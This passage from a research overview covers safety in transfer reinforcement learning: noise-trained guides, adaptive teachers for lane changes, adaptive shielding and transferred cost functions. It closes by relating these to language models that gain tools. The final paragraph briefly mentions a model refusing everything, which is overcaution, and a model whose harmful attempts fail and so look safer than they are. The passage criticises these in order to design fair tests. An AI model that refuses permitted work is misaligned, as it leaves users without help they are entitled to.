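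The mentor also has to behave in a way the agent can learn. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), shows that without such an assumption, any algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

Another option is to make early mistakes less harmful. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, start a robot arm at low torque in its new environment and allow more force only as it proves safe. Their rule for the torque limit is

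torque limit = acceptable damage / predicted probability of a violation.

If the acceptable damage is 1 in suitable units, a robot with a 20% chance of breaking a safety rule can use a torque of up to 5. Once the chance falls to 5%, it can use up to 20. The predicted chance includes a margin because the next policy update or the higher torque itself could make the robot less safe. In experiments, the robot improved at its task while expected damage stayed within the limit. The method assumes that weaker actions do less harm, which is reasonable for an arm but not for a drone that needs enough thrust to stay in the air.

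### Guides trained under disturbances

A designer can also prepare the agent for changes before it leaves the simulator. In the method of Yang and colleagues, a guide takes over from a student after a violation. The guide is guaranteed to be safe in a new task only if the safety-related dynamics stay the same. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to relax this condition by disturbing the guide's actions during training. These disturbances have much the same effect as a heavier body or a slippery floor, so a guide that copes with them may also cope with new dynamics.

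They prove that, for some distance δ, a guide that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the simulator's is also safe in the new environment. The conditions on actions, cost limits and observations are the same as in Yang and colleagues' theorem. But they define δ as the distance to the furthest environment that the guide might face, so the theorem assumes that the guide is already safe under the new dynamics. It does not show whether such a guide exists or how to train one.

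Zubia and colleagues tested how much the disturbances help, using guides that controlled a simulated point robot in three environments. They ran each guide with 64 combinations of mass and friction, from half to one and a half times the original values. The table compares guides trained without noise to guides trained with random noise that made up 29% of each action.

| Environment | Cost limit | Without noise: worst cost (average) | With noise: worst cost (average) |
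|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One hazard | 5 | 805 (317) | 3.2 (0.1) |
| Five hazards | 8 | 863 (269) | 96 (18) |
| Eight hazards and eight vases | 25 | 537 (89) | 859 (168) |

Noise made the guide safe under all 64 combinations in the easiest environment. In the second environment, it greatly reduced the cost, but not to the limit, and in the hardest, the noisy guide did worse. Zubia and colleagues caution that these figures come from a single batch of guides, so they don't show which amount of noise is best. The cost also did not fall steadily as the noise increased. In the easiest environment, 12% noise gave a worst cost of 874, higher than with no noise.

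A guide that is safe on its own may still be little help to a student. Zubia and colleagues paired the guide trained with 29% noise with a student that sampled its actions from its policy in the easiest environment. Averaged over the different dynamics, the student's penalties in its first round of training were 19% lower than when learning from scratch, but under the worst dynamics they were 195% higher. Zubia and colleagues explain that a guide can be safe under any dynamics by doing nothing, which teaches the student nothing. The student may also hand over control in a state that a careful guide never reaches by itself, such as moving fast towards a hazard.

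The best result came from the environment that had looked hardest, with five hazards, 50% more mass and 50% less friction. A student helped by the guide with 29% noise was almost completely safe from the start and began with much higher returns than a student with an ordinary guide. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison in one environment.

### Changing lanes among other cars

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* applies the same arrangement to motorway driving, but lets the teacher take over before a crash. The teacher learns in a simpler simulated environment, where it is rewarded only for the distance it covers. The student then has to move to the right-hand lane among other cars, and it incurs a cost whenever it is less than 1.2 seconds from another car. At 20 metres per second, this is a gap of 24 metres, and a gap of 12 metres gives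 a cost of 0.5. If the cost exceeds a threshold, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. The threshold rises as the student needs less help.

The table gives the share of trips that ended in a collision. The first three columns are for simulated traffic, and the last is for replayed recordings of real traffic on a US motorway.

| Method | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic | Recorded traffic |
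|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adaptive teacher | 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Teacher's policy, trained further | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| PPO with a multiplier, no teacher | 5% | 5% | 6% | 15% |

In simulation, the student trained with the adaptive teacher had about three quarters fewer collisions than PPO and drove faster. With recorded traffic, it crashed several times as often as in simulation. It crashed nearly as often as the policy that simply continued training, but still drove faster and kept larger gaps. The test itself may have caused some of the extra crashes, because recorded cars cannot brake or make room for the student.

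A source of safety knowledge, such as a teacher, can do harm in a new environment if the agent relies on it in the wrong way. With a fixed intervention threshold and none of the method's other adaptive parts, the student crashed on 34% to 39% of simulated trips, far more often than PPO did without a teacher. Restoring the other adaptive parts but keeping the threshold fixed reduced the crash rate to between 6% and 9%. The paper's theorem limits only how far the return of the shared driving can differ from the teacher's, and it does not guarantee safety.

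### Inferring the new dynamics while acting

A guide trained under disturbances has to be cautious enough for every environment it might face, but an agent that can identify its environment only needs enough caution for that one. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) take the second approach in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, for changes that the robot cannot observe directly, such as changes in its mass or friction.

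Before training the policy, they fit a set of neural networks g₁, g₂, …, each of which captures one pattern of motion. The predicted next state is a weighted sum of these patterns:

ŝ = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + …

In a new environment, the networks stay fixed and the robot recalculates the weights b₁, b₂, … from its latest movements. This is quick enough to do as it moves. The weights describe the current dynamics, and both the policy and the shield use them.

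When the robot is near a hazard, the shield works as follows:

1. The policy proposes several actions.
2. The model predicts where each action would lead.
3. The shield subtracts a safety margin from each predicted distance to the hazard. The margin grows when recent predictions have been poor.
4. The robot picks at random from the safest of the actions that still have some distance left. If there are none, it takes the least bad one.

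Kwon and colleagues prove that if the predictions stay within the margin at least 98% of the time and a safe action is always available, violations occur on at most 2% of steps in the long run. At that rate, a 1,000-step episode could contain 20 violations. The shield also checks only one or two steps ahead. On the three-step ledge, it would predict no fall within two steps and could allow leaving, even with a perfect model.

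The experiments used two Safety Gym robots on four tasks. In training, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied between 0.3 and 1.7 times their normal values. In testing, they were 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, and there were more obstacles. The competing methods received the true values as an input, while the shielded robot had to infer them. It still combined high returns with few violations on all the tasks. Some competitors also had few violations, but got much less reward. The averages come from only three training runs. Checking actions made each episode take between 5% and 45% longer to run.

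These results are consistent with the bridge argument. The hidden values are the same everywhere in an episode, so a robot can learn about friction near a hazard by moving around at a safe distance from it. If the only ice were a patch directly in front of the hazard, the robot could not learn about it this way. The model also needed 1,000 episodes of data beforehand, and Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence if those data cover extreme conditions poorly.

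### One cost function for two bodies

So far, the new environments have changed nothing about the robot's body except its mass. A new body makes most long-run values useless, because a four-legged robot doesn't stop or turn like one on wheels. A local cost can still apply, just as a speed limit applies to all vehicles.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, tested whether a cost function learned from feedback on one robot could be used to train another. An evaluator labels parts of the robot's behaviour as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns which states tend to appear in the unsafe parts. They trained the classifier on Safety Gym's point robot, without readings of the robot's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration. They then froze the classifier and used it to train a four-legged robot from scratch, with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier.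 For comparison, they also trained the four-legged robot with the true cost function.

| Task and measure | True cost function | Transferred cost function |
|---|---:|---:|
| Driving in a circle: return | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Driving in a circle: steps with a violation | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Reaching a goal: return | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Reaching a goal: cost (limit 40) | 40.9 | 37.3 |

With the transferred function, the robot was at least as safe and earned 17% to 26% less reward, averaged over three runs. The classifier tends to label some safe states as unsafe, which may explain both differences. However, the goal task is a weak test because the four-legged robot hardly learned it with either cost function, judging by the point robot's reward of about 26. Also, the evaluator was a program that applied the true cost function, and people would make more mistakes.

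The robot reused only the local cost and had to learn which movements would lead to a collision. Leaving out the readings about motion made the transfer possible, but the cost function therefore can't express a rule such as "slow down near people". A safe speed depends on how quickly a particular body can stop, so a rule about speed would need adjusting for each robot. Similarly, CoCoRL's limits still held after a change in dynamics because they apply to what the agent does, not how it does it.

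Earlier studies transferred constraints from a simulated four-legged "ant" to a point robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), two simpler comparison methods had no violations after the transfer but earned less reward than an agent trained without constraints. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated these transfers with another method and ten runs each, measuring reward and violations.

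### From conversation to tools

A language model's environment changes in a related way when its developer gives it tools. In *Safe RLHF*, people judged the harmfulness of written answers. The same model might later run commands, edit files or send messages. It would still produce text, so its actions would in a sense be the same, but their consequences would differ. A person can decide whether to act on an answer, whereas a computer carries out a command immediately.

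Some judgements should apply in both settings, much as the penalty for touching a hazard applies to both robots. A request to help stalk someone is harmful whether the model replies with advice or searches for the person's address. But the harm done by a command often depends on the state of the computer. The same command to delete a folder is harmless if there is a backup and may be irreversible if there isn't. Harm can also result from a series of steps that each look innocent. A model trained only on judgements of single answers has not been trained to predict such harm, as a long-run safety value is meant to do.

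The comparison with robots has limits. A robot in Safety Gym starts training with no information about hazards, but a language model's training text may have included the fact that deleting a database can be permanent. Such prior knowledge could help with the bridge, although a model that has it won't necessarily avoid the danger. Failure is also harder to define for a model with tools. A collision counts as a failure in every episode, but sending a file to a colleague may be what one user asked for and a breach of confidence for another.

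This makes transfer from conversation to tools harder to measure than transfer between robots. A model may accept a harmful task but lack the skill to complete it, which would make it look safer than it is. A fair test would present the same harmful aims as both questions and tasks, and count refusals separately from failed attempts. It would also include harmless tasks, because a model that refuses everything, like a guide that does nothing, is safe but useless.
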